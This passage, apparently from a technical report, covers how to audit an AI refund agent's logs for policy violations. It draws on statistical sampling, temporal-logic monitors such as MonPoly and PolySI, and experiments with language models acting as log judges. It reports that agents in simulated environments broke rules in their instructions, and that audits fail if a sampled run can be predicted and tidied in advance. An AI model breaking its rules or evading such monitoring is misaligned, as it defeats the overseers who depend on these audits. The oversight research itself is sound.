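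This sample size depends on the size of the log, unlike the one given by the rule of three. If 1% of the refunds in a log of 5 million are part of a double refund, the auditor needs to sample about 55,000 for a 95% chance of including both refunds from at least one pair. In a log of 50 million, the auditor needs about 173,000. If a violation is visible in a single refund and affects 1% of them, a sample of 300 gives the same 95% chance of finding one in either log.

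Sampling whole groups of related records fixes this. To sample invoices instead of refunds, a program can combine each invoice number with a secret key, hash the result, and keep the invoices whose hashes fall in the lowest 3% of possible values. All refunds of one invoice get the same hash, so they are either all in the sample or all outside it, even if they are months apart or in different files. The sample then keeps about 30 of every 1,000 double refunds.

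Since a program can check constraint B on the full log, the method is more useful for rules that require reading, such as a rule that the agent must never contradict what it told the same customer in an earlier conversation. The auditor can sample customers and read everything the agent said to each of them. The upper limit then applies to customers, so if 100,000 sampled customers had 300,000 conversations and the auditor finds no contradiction, the limit is 3 in 100,000 customers. The auditor can still miss a contradiction if a customer has two accounts and nothing in the log links them.

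Grouping only helps if each violation stays within a small group that the auditor can identify in advance:

- Constraint C has no such groups, because any refused customer might have a stronger claim than any paid customer.
- A fraud ring can connect accounts that have nothing else in common. If the auditor samples 3% of accounts, the chance of including all four members of a ring is about one in 1.2 million.
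- When several agents share a budget, the auditor can take all transactions that use that budget. But those transactions may also use other budgets, and following every connection could lead to most of the log.

Sampling can still let an auditor check constraint C with fewer comparisons if a labeller has already reduced every claim to a list of attributes. The auditor picks 30,000 refused claims at random and compares each with all 5 million paid ones, which takes two and a half minutes at a billion comparisons per second. This shows, for each sampled claim, whether the agent paid an equal or weaker one, so the rule of three applies again. If the auditor finds no violation, the upper limit on the violation rate is 1 in 10,000 refused customers. However, the labeller has to read every paid claim first, so sampling saves very little reading.

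### Reading more of the runs that matter

With a simple random sample, the auditor spends most of their time on small refunds. In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the log into groups and decides how many runs to read from each.

Suppose the retailer wants to know how much the agent paid out after making promises that policy forbids. The log contains 100,000 refunds of $800 and 4.9 million refunds of $40, and the auditor can read 10,000 runs. A simple random sample would include only about 200 of the large refunds. The auditor instead reads 5,000 from each group and finds 100 violations among the large refunds and 10 among the small ones.

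Taken together, that is 110 violations in 10,000 runs, or 1.1%, but this number is far too high for the log as a whole because the auditor read so many large refunds. Each large refund in the sample represents 100,000 / 5,000 = 20 refunds in the log, and each small one represents 4,900,000 / 5,000 = 980. The correct estimates are:

| | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations in the log | Estimated money |
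|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 refunds | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | $1,600,000 |
| $40 refunds | 10 | 980 | 9,800 | $392,000 |
| Total | 110 | | 11,800 (0.24% of refunds) | $1,992,000 |

The estimate of the total amount has a standard error, or typical distance from the truth, of about $200,000. A simple random sample of the same size would have a standard error of about $800,000, because it would contain only about four large violations and each would add $400,000 to the estimate. The stratified sample is less accurate for the number of violations, with a standard error of about 3,100 instead of 2,400, because most violations are small refunds and the auditor read fewer of those.

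Importance sampling gives each record its own chance of selection. Auditors often make the chance proportional to the amount, so that an $800 refund is 20 times as likely to be in the sample as a $40 one. FRC's review calls this "monetary unit sampling". To estimate a total, the auditor divides each result by the record's chance of selection.

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, calculated how likely an auditor should be to select each transaction to get the most precise estimate of the share of money that a company misreported. Ideally, the probability would be proportional to the misreported amount. The auditor doesn't know these amounts in advance, but can use a model's predictions instead. In simulations with predictions within 10% of the truth, this required fewer checks than selecting transactions by their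 amount alone.

If nobody knows how good the guesses are, Shekhar and colleagues recommend selecting transactions by amount and using the guesses only to adjust the estimate. During the audit, their method compares the guesses with what the auditor finds and gives the guesses little weight if they don't match. The simulations used artificial data, some with only 200 transactions. The audit firm PricewaterhouseCoopers helped fund the work.

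Unequal chances can go badly wrong if some are close to zero. When a model gives a run a 1-in-a-million chance of selection, and that run turns up in the sample as a violation, it counts as a million violations. With a chance of exactly zero, the auditor will never find out that the model was wrong. The auditor should therefore set a minimum chance for every run. (Fixed rules that send only suspicious runs to a reviewer have the same weakness.)

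### Stopping early

So far, the auditor has chosen the sample size in advance. In practice, an auditor who finds a violation near the end will be tempted to read more runs. Suppose they want to exclude a violation rate of 1%. They read 300 runs, which is enough if they find no violations. If they find exactly one, they read another 174, because one violation in 474 runs also gives an upper limit of 1%. If the true rate is 1%, an auditor who follows this procedure will wrongly exclude it about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and each further extension increases the error.

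A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It gives a new interval after every run, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true rate. The auditor can look at the results after every run and stop whenever they like.

Shekhar and colleagues construct confidence sequences from imaginary bets. Suppose the auditor wants to reject the claim that at least 1% of runs are violations. They start with $1, and before reading each run, they bet that it will be compliant, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 1%. If the claim is true, the auditor can't expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the probability that they ever reach $20 is at most 1 in 20. They can therefore reject the claim as soon as they have $20.

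An auditor who bets everything each time multiplies their money by 1/0.99 with every compliant run and reaches $20 after 299 of them. This is the rule of three again, but a single violation leaves the auditor with nothing. If they bet half their money each time, they need 595 compliant runs, but a violation only halves their money, and about 138 more compliant runs make up for it. Better strategies adjust the bets to the results so far. To get an interval, the auditor bets separately against every possible rate and keeps the rates not yet rejected.

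These methods are most developed for elections. A risk-limiting audit guarantees at most a stated chance, such as 5%, of confirming an announced winner who didn't really win. *RiLACS* (2021) proves that this guarantee holds if auditors confirm the result as soon as the whole confidence interval is on the winner's side. They can also continue the audit after that point without weakening the guarantee.

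The number of ballots an audit needs depends on the margin and on what the auditors compare. If they only look at who each sampled ballot is for, halving the margin roughly quadruples the number needed. If they can compare each sampled ballot with the machine's record of it, halving the margin only about doubles the number, because an accurate count produces almost no differences. For a 1% margin in Connecticut and a 5% risk limit, Fuller and colleagues report that comparing individual ballots takes about 1,200 ballots, while recounting whole batches takes more than 500,000.

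The retailer can use the same approach for a claim such as "at most 1 run in 1,000 contains a forbidden promise". If the true rate is much lower than that, the audit will end after a few thousand runs. If it is close to 1 in 1,000, the audit may take a very long time, as in a close election.

### Sampling events within a run

An auditor can also sample individual events from a single very long run. Computer scientists study this idea as property testing, which Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron introduced in 1998. A tester reads only a few positions of a sequence and decides whether the sequence has some property or is far from having it.

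A pattern is regular if a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize it while reading the events in order. Every LTL rule about finished runs is regular. The auditor chooses a share ε, such as 1%, and calls a run ε-far from the pattern if at least that share of its events would have to change for it to match. In 2001, Alon, Krivelevich, Newman and Szegedy proved that every regular pattern has a tester that accepts every matching run, rejects ε-far runs with probability above 2/3, and reads a number of events that depends on the pattern and ε but not on the length of the run.

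The simplest case is a rule that some event never happens, such as "no tool call returns an error". A run is 1%-far from this rule if at least 1% of its events are errors. By the rule of three, a random sample of 300 events from such a run has a 95% chance of including an error, even if the run has a billion events. The stricter version of constraint A requires a new approval after each large refund. Every refund looks fine by itself, so the tester has to read stretches of neighbouring events and look for two large refunds with no approval between them.

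*The Trichotomy of Regular Property Testing* (Bathie and Fijalkow, 2025) showed that regular patterns fall into exactly three groups. Some require a number of reads proportional to 1/ε, some require a number proportional to log(1/ε)/ε, and some require none once the run is long enough. The classification covers testers that choose all positions in advance and never reject a matching run.

Testing constraint A in its original form requires no reads, so the theorem guarantees little about detecting a single forbidden event. Suppose the agent pays $740 without approval in a run of 10,000 events. Changing the first event to an approval would make the run compliant, because one early approval covers everything after it. The run is therefore one change, or 0.01% of its events, away from compliance. Every other run that breaks the rule is also one change away, so no run of more than 100 events can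 be 1%-far from constraint A, and a program that answers "compliant" without reading anything meets the definition of a tester.

To detect a violation that one change would fix in a run of n events, the auditor would have to lower ε to 1/n. The tester would then have to read about 1/ε = n events, as many as the run contains. Property testing is useful for faults that affect a fixed share of a very long run, such as a damaged recording or a tool that fails every few minutes. According to Bathie and Fijalkow, other researchers have used it to find race conditions (errors in the timing of parallel processes) in the records of distributed systems.

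### Conditions for a valid sample

All the error limits above assume that the retailer and its agent can't predict which runs the auditor will read. If the auditor always takes every hundredth run, somebody could tidy up those runs beforehand. It is safest to fix the log's contents first, for example by giving the root of its hash tree to an outside witness, and draw the random numbers afterwards. People are also bad at picking runs at random by hand. The FRC's reviewers found several audits whose paperwork called the selection random although the auditors had picked items without any system, which makes bias more likely.

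The auditor also needs a complete list of runs. If 100 runs are missing from a list of 10 million, and all of them are violations, the true rate could be twice the limit of 1 in 100,000 even if the listed runs are within that limit. A larger sample from the same list wouldn't include the missing runs. The PCAOB's standard recommends drawing the sample from a source that includes the missing items, such as shipping documents when an auditor suspects unrecorded sales. The retailer's auditor could start from the payment company's list of refunds and look for the run behind each one.

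Election auditors need an accurate count of the ballots in each batch, and errors about as large as the margin can invalidate the audit. In the model Fuller and colleagues use, counting by hand takes 95% to 99% of the total time in large states with moderate margins. They propose weighing the stacks to get a rough count, checking the machine's exact count against it, and counting only some randomly selected batches by hand. With a 3% margin in California, this would make an audit that compares individual ballots about 438 times faster. For the retailer, comparing the number of refunds in the log with the payment company's monthly total would be a similarly quick first check.

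Finally, someone has to read each sampled run correctly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* considers how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before applying the rule of three to a trial that found none. If a reader misses one violation in five, the limit after 300,000 clean runs is about 1 in 80,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. The auditor can make this correction only after measuring the reader's errors. Some sampled runs may also be unreadable because the retailer deleted the text. Under PCAOB's standard, an auditor who tests a company's internal controls should ordinarily count items that can't be examined as violations. Replacing unreadable runs with others would let a company hide violations by deleting the text.

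### Sampling in financial audits

Financial auditors have sampled for decades. The PCAOB's standard gives an example in which an auditor finds no failures in 60 items and concludes that the failure rate is probably at most 5%, which matches the rule of three (3/60 = 5%). The retailer would need a far larger sample, because a 5% limit would allow 500,000 violations in its log.

The FRC reviewed seven large audit firms and found that they test between 10 and 60 items for a control that operates several times a day. Most plan for zero failures. Two firms have a separate option that allows one failure but increases the sample from 25 to 40. Such small samples can be reasonable because auditors combine them with other evidence, and because a payment can be correct even if its approval is missing. An auditor who used a sample of 60 for an AI agent without this context would learn very little about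 rare violations.

Auditing standards regulate how auditors sample more than how many items they sample. The FRC's version of the international sampling standard requires auditors to give every item a chance of selection and to take a sample large enough to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptable level. The PCAOB's standard allows both statistical and judgement-based samples. Auditors should examine every item whose potential error is too large to leave to chance, sample the rest, and project the errors they find onto the whole group. If they divided the items into groups, they project the errors for each group separately and add up the results.

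Some auditors now want to replace samples with checks of every transaction. Accountancy Age's *The end of sampling?* (2025) argues that modern software can test all of a company's invoices, instead of 100 of them, for correct tax and approval limits, which greatly reduces the risk that the auditor misses something by chance. Huang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Full Population Testing versus Traditional Sampling*, compared both methods on purchase transactions and found that full testing identified problematic ones more effectively and efficiently. Preparing the data takes extra work at first, but an auditor told the Journal of Accountancy that full testing usually takes less time than sampling by the third year.

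Defenders of sampling give several reasons for not testing everything. Some firms told the FRC that many clients' data is too poor for full testing and that people with the right skills are hard to recruit. A reader who wrote to the Journal of Accountancy about a June 1998 article worried that full testing would raise expectations of an audit to an unacceptable level. The PCAOB's standard also notes that an auditor who examines every item can still miss an error by choosing the wrong test or misreading a document.

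Full testing can also flag more transactions than anyone has time to investigate. CAQ (2023), an industry group for US audit firms, asked for guidance on handling them. In explaining its 2024 rule change, the PCAOB said that auditors should determine whether the flagged items, individually or together, indicate errors or weak controls.

For the retailer, each side is right about different constraints. A program can compare every refund with the approval limit, so sampling would only make that check worse. Whether the agent made a forbidden promise depends on what the conversation means, so a careful reading of a sample may give a better estimate of how often that happens than a poor reading of the whole log.

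## Benchmarks of exact checkers on large logs

The running times given so far for constraints A to C are calculations that assume a fixed number of simple steps per second. Researchers have also timed exact checkers on large logs, mostly from office computers, phones and databases rather than AI agents. The results also apply to a refund agent if its log consists of structured events, because a checker only handles names, values and timestamps, and a refund record has the same form as a login record. The timings don't include the computation needed to produce structured events. If approvals exist only as chat messages, labeling them with a language model could take far more computation than the check itself.

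### How MonPoly checks a rule

The program MonPoly checks logs against rules written in metric first-order temporal logic, which combines the time limits of MTL with variables that can stand for customers or invoices. MonPoly can also count and add up values. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) gives the example of a rule that no user may withdraw more than $10,000 within 30 days. In the paper's sample log, Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, so MonPoly reports day 30, her name and the total of $12,000. Charlie's two withdrawals total $11,000, but the rule allows them because they are 40 days apart.

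The retailer could limit each customer's refunds in the same way, but the rule would have to mention each event's position in the log. MonPoly treats records as a set, so without the position it would count two $400 refunds to the same customer as one.

MonPoly splits a rule into its parts and keeps a table for each part that refers to the past. If a rule requires every large refund to have an approval for the same invoice within the previous 72 hours, MonPoly keeps a table of approved invoices and the time of each one's latest approval. For every new log entry, it adds any new approvals, deletes approvals older than 72 hours, and flags as violations any large refunds whose invoices are not in the table.

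The table stays small because old approvals drop out of it. Without a time limit, it can keep growing as the log grows. Basin, Krstić and colleagues point out in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective* that even checking whether a value has occurred before can take memory proportional to everything the monitor has read. Constraint B requires this kind of check.

MonPoly also rejects rules that would require an infinite table. A natural way to write "a manager must approve every report within six days" uses one variable for the report and one for the manager. If nobody approves a report, every possible manager has failed to approve it, and MonPoly can't list them all. The auditor has to write "there is a manager who approves the report" instead. A rule that a supervisor must approve every refund needs the same change.

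### Logs from Nokia and Google

The first large test of MonPoly used logs from a Nokia project that collected phone locations, calls and text messages. The rules required, for example, that when people wanted their data deleted, it was removed from every system that held it. Judging by Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu's comparison with a later Google log, the Nokia log had roughly 260 million events, slightly more than the retailer's.

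*Monitoring Data Usage in Distributed Systems* (Basin, Harvan and colleagues, 2013) describes the main difficulty as checking systems whose parts each observe only their own actions. The retailer has this problem if supervisors approve refunds in a separate ticketing system. When an approval and a refund have the same timestamp, the two logs don't show which came first. Deciding whether a rule holds for every possible order is coNP-complete, even if the rule has no variables.

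For the Nokia logs, the researchers merged all events with the same timestamp and used only rules for which merging doesn't affect the verdict. Merging can affect the verdict for Constraint A, which can depend on the order of two events with the same timestamp. The retailer could fix this by requiring the approval to have an earlier timestamp than the refund. But if the clocks count only whole seconds, this would wrongly flag a refund that follows its approval within the same second.

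The largest of these tests is the Google study, *Scalable Offline Monitoring* (Basin, Caronni and colleagues, 2014). It checked two years of logs from more than 35,000 computers with access to sensitive resources. The relevant records contained 26 billion events and took up 0.4 terabytes. Earlier researchers had also split logs between machines, but on a much smaller scale. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) mentions experiments with just over nine million entries and simpler rules without variables.

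Basin and colleagues divided the Google log into 10,000 slices by hashing the name of each computer, then ran MonPoly on 1,000 machines. They checked six rules separately:

| Rule | Total time | Slowest slice | Most memory for a slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering login details takes at least one second | 2 h 4 min | 46 min | 6 MB |
| A computer was updated in the 3 days before a login | 2 h 10 min | 51 min | 10 MB |
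| Remote sessions last no more than 24 hours | 11 h 56 min | 10 h 40 min | 510 MB |
| Computers in use are updated every 3 days | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 6 min | 13 MB |
| An update finishes within 30 minutes of its download | 2 h 28 min | 1 h 1 min | 6 MB |
| A computer skips an update only if it had one in the last 24 hours | 2 h 13 min | 48 min | 7 MB |

Checking each rule on a single machine would have taken about three weeks. If the work had been spread evenly over 1,000 machines, it would have taken about half an hour. The rule about remote sessions took nearly 12 hours because a few slices were very large. Half the slices were no larger than 61 megabytes, but the largest was 1.8 gigabytes, and this rule's nested time conditions made large slices especially slow to check. An auditor can divide such slices further, for example by session, or stop checking them after a time limit. Violations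 found in the other slices remain valid, but any in the abandoned slices go unreported.

Checking 26 billion events in three weeks works out to about 14,000 events per second. At that rate, one machine would take four hours to check a rule on the retailer's 200 million events, which is fast enough for a nightly check. The earlier idealized estimate for constraint A was 20 minutes, so this general tool from 2014 was about 12 times slower.

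Google kept the violations confidential, but Basin and colleagues mention two patterns. Some users accessed sensitive resources on Monday before their computers had updated after the weekend, and the update process malfunctioned for a time on certain types of computer. An auditor can see such patterns only by combining violations from many machines.

### Which rules can be split

The slices at Google didn't overlap because every event in all six rules identifies a computer, and no rule compares two computers. Splitting is less efficient when some events lack the value that determines the slice. Basin and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring a registration server to receive a notification soon after every login. Login records contain a computer and a session number, but notifications contain only the session number. An auditor who splits the log by computer must therefore copy every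 notification into every slice, whereas splitting by session number requires no copies.

The log can be split by run to check constraint A and by invoice to check constraint B, without copying any entries. A rule that takes revoked supervisors into account needs a copy of every revocation in every slice, because a revocation doesn't belong to any run. These copies add little to each slice as long as revocations are rare. In the worst case, every slice contains the whole log, so splitting has no benefit.

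An auditor can also split a log by time if the rule has a time limit. For a rule that sessions last no more than 24 hours, each slice must include an extra day at the end. MonPoly then reads every event twice if the slices are one day long, but only a seventh of the events twice if they are one week long. Constraint B has no time limit, so a slice for December would need all refunds since January.

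Once the log is split, many slices contain moments at which nothing relevant happened. Deleting these moments makes the check faster but can change the verdict for rules that require something to be absent. For example, if a rule requires a moment without an alarm soon after each login, the deleted moments may be the only ones that satisfied it.

Constraint C is harder to split because the checker may have to compare any refused claim with any paid one. The retrospective describes a method from database research that splits by several variables at once. The retailer could divide its refused claims and its paid claims into 32 groups each, then create a slice for each of the 1,024 pairs of groups. Every pair of a refused and a paid claim is in exactly one slice, but each claim is in 32 slices. With 5 million claims of each kind, the machines still have to make 2.5 × 10¹³ comparisons in total.

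### Newer monitors

Recent measurements suggest that checking simple rules takes a few microseconds per event. *RyBench* (2026), a framework for testing monitors, sent MonPoly 100,000 events per second and measured the delay before each verdict. The median delay was 4.5 to 6.5 microseconds with a fast messaging system and 18.3 to 23.9 with a slower one. A dummy program that answered without checking anything took 2.7 to 3.0 microseconds with the fast system and 16.8 to 17.6 with the slower one, so most of the delay with the slower system was communication. At 100,000 events per second, checking the retailer's log would take 33 minutes. But each test had only 200,000 events and lasted two seconds, too short to show whether a monitor slows down as its tables grow.

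*Reelay* (Ulus, 2026) describes a newer monitor that merges identical parts of a rule so that it evaluates each part only once per event. Reelay accepts only rules about the past, which is enough for constraints A and B. It can compare variables only for equality, so it could match invoice numbers but not check whether one customer's claim is stronger than another's.

MonPoly has also had bugs, so an exact method doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Its developers built a slower version called VeriMon and proved its main algorithm correct with software that checks every step of a proof. Running both programs on random inputs revealed several previously unknown errors in MonPoly. The retailer could check a small part of its log with two independent programs and investigate any differences.

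Preparing the log can be a lot of work even without a language model. In another study, the MonPoly team checked the Internet Computer, a network of more than 1,200 machines that runs financial and other applications. The team first had to translate the detailed, nested logs into simpler events. One of the team's rules compares how often each machine writes log messages with the median for its group, and reports machines that differ by more than 10% from the recent range. The retailer could use a similar rule to find a version of its agent that suddenly pays more refunds than the others.

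### Database histories

Checking a log for errors like the two refund agents' overspending is NP-complete in general, but current programs can often check large logs for them. PolySI, introduced in *Efficient Black-box Checking of Snapshot Isolation in Databases* (2023), checks snapshot isolation, which guarantees that each transaction reads the data as it was at one moment and that two overlapping transactions can't both change the same record.

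PolySI first builds a graph of the transactions, with an arrow for each order that follows from the sessions and the recorded reads. For any two transactions that changed the same record, it adds a choice between the two possible orders. Twenty such choices allow about a million combinations.

PolySI then rules out any option that would create a forbidden cycle in the graph. When it rules one out, it adds the arrows from the other option, which may settle further choices. It repeats this until nothing changes, then gives the remaining choices to a solver, which searches for a combination without a forbidden cycle.

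Suppose the retailer has separate budgets for Europe and America. One agent changes the European balance and another changes the American one. One report then shows the new European balance with the old American one, and a second report shows the reverse. The first report is possible only if the European change came first, and the second only if the American change did. No order fits both reports, so PolySI returns the cycle as evidence of a violation.

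Most choices disappeared before the solver started in the tests, which used at least 10,000 transactions each:

| Test data | Choices at first | Choices left for the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale orders | 386,000 | 0 |
| Auction website | 14,000 | 149 |
| Twitter clone | 59,000 | 277 |
| Random operations, 95% reads | 4,000 | 29 |
| Random operations, 50% reads | 90,000 | 2,565 |
| Random operations, 30% reads | 167,000 | 6,962 |

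In the wholesale data, every transaction that changed a record had read it first. The log therefore showed which value each write replaced, so PolySI could reconstruct the full order with no choices left to make. Without this step, the program ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes on the same data. Refund agents that read a budget before changing it produce logs with the same property.

Elle, another checker, infers the order of writes from the data. In its tests, transactions add items to lists, so a later read of "a, b, c" shows that a was added first, then b, then c. This works only if the application stores its data in such a form. Elle also relies on the start and end times of transactions to find all violations, and according to the PolySI paper, Elle skips some checks to save time.

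PolySI's developers compared it with two other programs, dbcop and Cobra, on a computer with a six-core processor and 48 gigabytes of memory. Dbcop uses Biswas and Enea's method, which has a bound of about 10⁶⁶ steps for 2,000 transactions in 20 sessions. Cobra checks serializability with a solver and a graphics processor. The developers adapted Cobra to check snapshot isolation, and the adaptation typically doubles the number of transactions it has to process.

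When many transactions used the same few records, dbcop and the adapted Cobra without a graphics processor both exceeded the 180-second limit. With a graphics processor, Cobra finished but took six times as long as PolySI. In a fairer comparison, each program checked the guarantee it was designed for. PolySI was up to three times faster on five of six data sets, and Cobra was faster on the sixth, the wholesale data, for which it has a shortcut.

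In its largest test, PolySI checked a million transactions in at most four hours with less than 40 gigabytes of memory. It also reproduced all 2,477 known violations in a collection from earlier database versions and found new violations in three databases. In one of them, MariaDB-Galera, two transactions read the same value and both overwrote it, which is how the refund agents overspent. Galera's developers then removed the claim that their software provides snapshot isolation.

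Like Biswas and Enea's method, PolySI requires every written value to be unique or to carry a unique tag. PolySI and its competitors also don't handle searches such as "all open claims above $500". If an agent relied on such a search while another added a claim, the check could miss the resulting error.

### Rules about pairs of records

Database researchers call rules like B and C denial constraints because they forbid two records from meeting a list of conditions together. The naive way to check such a constraint is to test every pair of records.

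A faster program first groups the records by any values that must be equal, so it compares records only within a group. For conditions such as "at least as old" or "at least as expensive", it can arrange the records in a search tree and skip regions that can't contain a match. Rapidash, a detector published in 2024, uses this idea.

The search tree's advantage shrinks with each additional attribute. For N claims with d numeric attributes, a textbook method takes roughly N × (log₂ N)^(d−1) steps. With 10 million claims and a billion steps per second, that is about 5 seconds for three attributes, 49 minutes for five, and 19 hours for six. Comparing all refused claims with all paid ones takes seven hours, so the search tree no longer helps at six attributes. Grouping still helps if the policy treats some attributes as categories, such as product type.

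### The closest permitted run

An auditor may want to know how far a run departed from the correct procedure, not just whether it did. Researchers in process mining, the study of business logs, measure this with an alignment, which is the smallest change, made by adding and deleting events, that turns the recorded run into a permitted one.

Suppose the procedure is to look up the order, get a photograph, get approval and then pay, but the agent looks up the order, pays, and then gets approval. The smallest correction takes three changes, counting a move as one deletion and one addition. The auditor adds the missing photograph and either moves the approval before the payment or moves the payment after the approval. An alignment therefore measures the size of the departure but doesn't always identify which event was wrong.

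The program searches through combinations of a position in the run and a stage in the procedure. A run of 20 events has 21 positions, and ten steps in a fixed order have 11 stages, which makes 231 combinations. If the agent may do the ten steps in any order, there are 1,024 stages and 21,504 combinations. With thirty steps in any order, there are more than 20 billion combinations. Many refund runs probably follow the same steps, so the retailer can save time by aligning each distinct sequence only once.

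Martin Bauer, Han van der Aa and Matthias Weidlich proposed in 2019 to align a random sample of runs and stop once another run is unlikely to add new information. This suits a retailer that wants to know how well its agent follows the procedure overall. Sampling would not find every refund made without approval, but a monitor can find those without computing alignments.

### Limits for constraints A to C

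Constraint A is well within the measured range. The retailer's log is less than 1% of the size of Google's, and its runs are short and independent, so a few very large slices are unlikely to delay the check. One machine should finish in a few hours, even at 2014 speeds.

The Google results are less informative about constraint B because all six rules had time limits of a few days at most. A monitor for B has to store 5 million invoices. If a general tool used 100 bytes for each, they would take up 500 megabytes, about as much memory as the largest slice needed for the rule about remote sessions.

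Checking the shared budget is closer to the limit of what exact checkers can handle. A year's five million refunds are five times as many transactions as in PolySI's largest test, but one month's refunds, about 420,000, are within the tested range. PolySI's developers suggest taking regular snapshots of the data so that only the transactions since the latest one need checking. The retailer could take one at the end of each month.

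For constraint C, the number of attributes matters more than the size of the log. With up to five numeric attributes, a search tree should take less than an hour on one machine. With more, the retailer can compare every refused claim with every paid one, which would take seven hours on one machine or about 25 seconds on a thousand. This comparison would take 100 times as long for a log ten times as large, or about a month on one machine and 42 minutes on a thousand.

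## Experiments on language models as log readers

An exact checker can't determine whether an agent has broken constraint D, because the rule is about what the agent's sentences mean. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for false statements by its chatbot, a case that Alamdari and colleagues call a cautionary tale for other companies. To search millions of conversations for such statements, a company will probably need a language model.

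The model can act as an LLM judge, which reads the rule and the record and decides whether the record breaks it. It can also label events for a formal monitor, as in TRAC, answering only small questions about single events, such as "is this message an approval?"

A monitor helps only if the rule has a structure that a program can check. Constraint D is the formula □¬d, where d means "this message contains a forbidden promise", so the labeller does almost all of the checking. Constraint A benefits much more from a monitor when approvals exist only as chat messages, because the labeller finds the approvals and the monitor checks the order.

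### Judges compared with a labeller and a monitor

Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches on logs from three simulated environments. The agents were language models, which sometimes broke the rules in their instructions.

| Environment | Task | Rules | Example of a rule | Accuracy of six labellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | Deliver 20 packages with one truck | 27 | Load package 1 at most once | 77–79% |
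| TextWorld | Cook a meal in a text game | 4 | After taking an item, examine it in the next step | 87–99% |
| ScienceWorld | Measure a temperature in a text game | 5 | Measure substance B before putting it in a box | 98–99% |

They tested four methods on 40 runs each:

- a judge that received the log and the rules in English
- a judge that also received one to three examples of compliance or violation for each rule
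- a judge that received the examples and a list of the facts that were true at each step
- a labeller combined with TRAC with Reset, the version of their monitor that restarts a rule after each verdict

They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are real) with recall (another name for the true-positive rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

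The labeller with TRAC had the highest F1 scores in all three environments. Even small labellers with TRAC did better than the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges the true facts did not reliably improve their scores, so their main difficulty was probably combining events over time, not recognizing them.

In the Trucks environment, the size of the labeller made almost no difference. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, labelled 77% of the facts correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 78%. This may be because a fact such as "area 1 of the truck is free" depends on earlier events, while the prompt was about the current action.

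An F1 score from a test also doesn't apply to a log with a different base rate of violations. The checker in the earlier base-rate example has an F1 of 0.90 if one run in ten is a violation, but 0.15 if one in 1,000 is.

### Was the comparison fair to the judges?

Alamdari and colleagues determined the correct answers by running TRAC with Reset on perfect labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only through labelling errors, whereas a judge could also lose points if its interpretation of a rule differed from the formula.

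The restarts make such differences likely. Suppose a rule allows one payment per customer, and the agent makes three. The second payment is a violation, so TRAC with Reset restarts the rule and counts the third payment as the first. A judge that flags both the second and third payments has understood the English rule correctly but is marked wrong on the third. The judges' published prompt doesn't mention restarts, which probably lowered their scores somewhat, though measuring the effect would require rescoring the logs.

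The judges also had a harder task than the labeller. Each judge received all the rules and the whole log in one prompt and had to give a verdict on every action, while the labeller considered one step at a time. The judges also had no tools. A model that can run code could list the relevant events and check their order with a short program, doing the jobs of both labeller and monitor. Alamdari and colleagues propose testing monitors written by language models in future work.

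All seven models in the study came out in 2024 or 2025, and the strongest were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study has no results for the much stronger models of 2026, so the gap between judges and TRAC may now be smaller. The argument for a monitor doesn't depend entirely on that gap, because a program that checks order exactly costs little to run and stays accurate however long the list of rules is.

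In a separate experiment, the same monitor guided agents while they worked. It sampled possible continuations to estimate the risk of a violation within the next three steps. If the risk was too high, it chose the safest of five proposed actions, added a reminder of the rule to the prompt, or switched to a copy of the model instructed only to follow the rules. Every combination of model and environment had fewer violations with at least one of these interventions, without a significant loss in task performance.

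### Distance, number of rules and facts per event

Alamdari and colleagues also generated artificial logs to isolate the judges' difficulty with time. A typical entry reads "Step 5: Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer." The labels are obvious, and the attributes are random, so a model can't guess that one event will follow another, as it might guess that a payment follows an invoice. Half of the logs satisfied the rule, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

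The simple rule was ◇(A ∧ ○◇B), meaning that A happens at some point and B happens later. The complex rule was a tree that required a toucan, then a crane or a pelican, then one of two animals depending on the previous one, and so on. The sequence could follow any of 16 paths, all ending with the same animal.

| What increased | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Small models got worse from about 10 steps and fell almost to chance. The strongest models stayed accurate. | The strongest models got worse too. Small models fell to chance. |
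| Number of rules to judge at once, from 1 to 20 | Small models got notably worse. | The strongest models got worse too. |
| Number of facts in each event | Small models got worse. The strongest models stayed accurate. | The strongest models got worse too. |

These tests don't fully separate the effects of distance between events, log length and number of complex rules. The logs became longer as the distance increased, so the models may have done worse because of the length rather than the distance. The typical distance also rose, from about 23 steps to 117, when the number of complex rules rose from one to five.

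The results are fairly reassuring for a retailer with 20-event runs and simple rules. A strong model should be able to judge constraint A on such a run, although a small model may make mistakes when the approval and the refund are just ten events apart. The results are less reassuring for an agent session with thousands of events and a long rulebook. If the retailer has to use a judge there, it should ask about one rule at a time and include only the relevant events.

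Rewording the rules is unlikely to be enough. In tests on seven rule patterns and 200-step logs, the researchers gave judges each rule in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula. No format reliably improved accuracy across models and patterns.

### Errors in translating rules into formulas

A monitor with perfect labels still gives the wrong verdict if the formula doesn't match the rule. TRAC's experiments didn't measure this risk because they didn't use automatic translation from English. The researchers translated the TextWorld and ScienceWorld rules by hand, and a program converted the Trucks rules from another formal language.

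Their list of patterns shows how easily a translation can go wrong. One informal rule is "Whenever a square appears, a fox should not appear until a circle appears." The precise version adds that the circle must eventually appear. A retailer might have a similar rule that after a fraud investigation begins (f), the agent makes no payment (p) until a supervisor clears the customer (c):

□(f → (¬p U c))

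As with constraint A, plain "until" is too strict, because the formula is false if the supervisor never clears the customer, even when the agent pays nothing. The retailer probably wants □(f → (¬p W c)).

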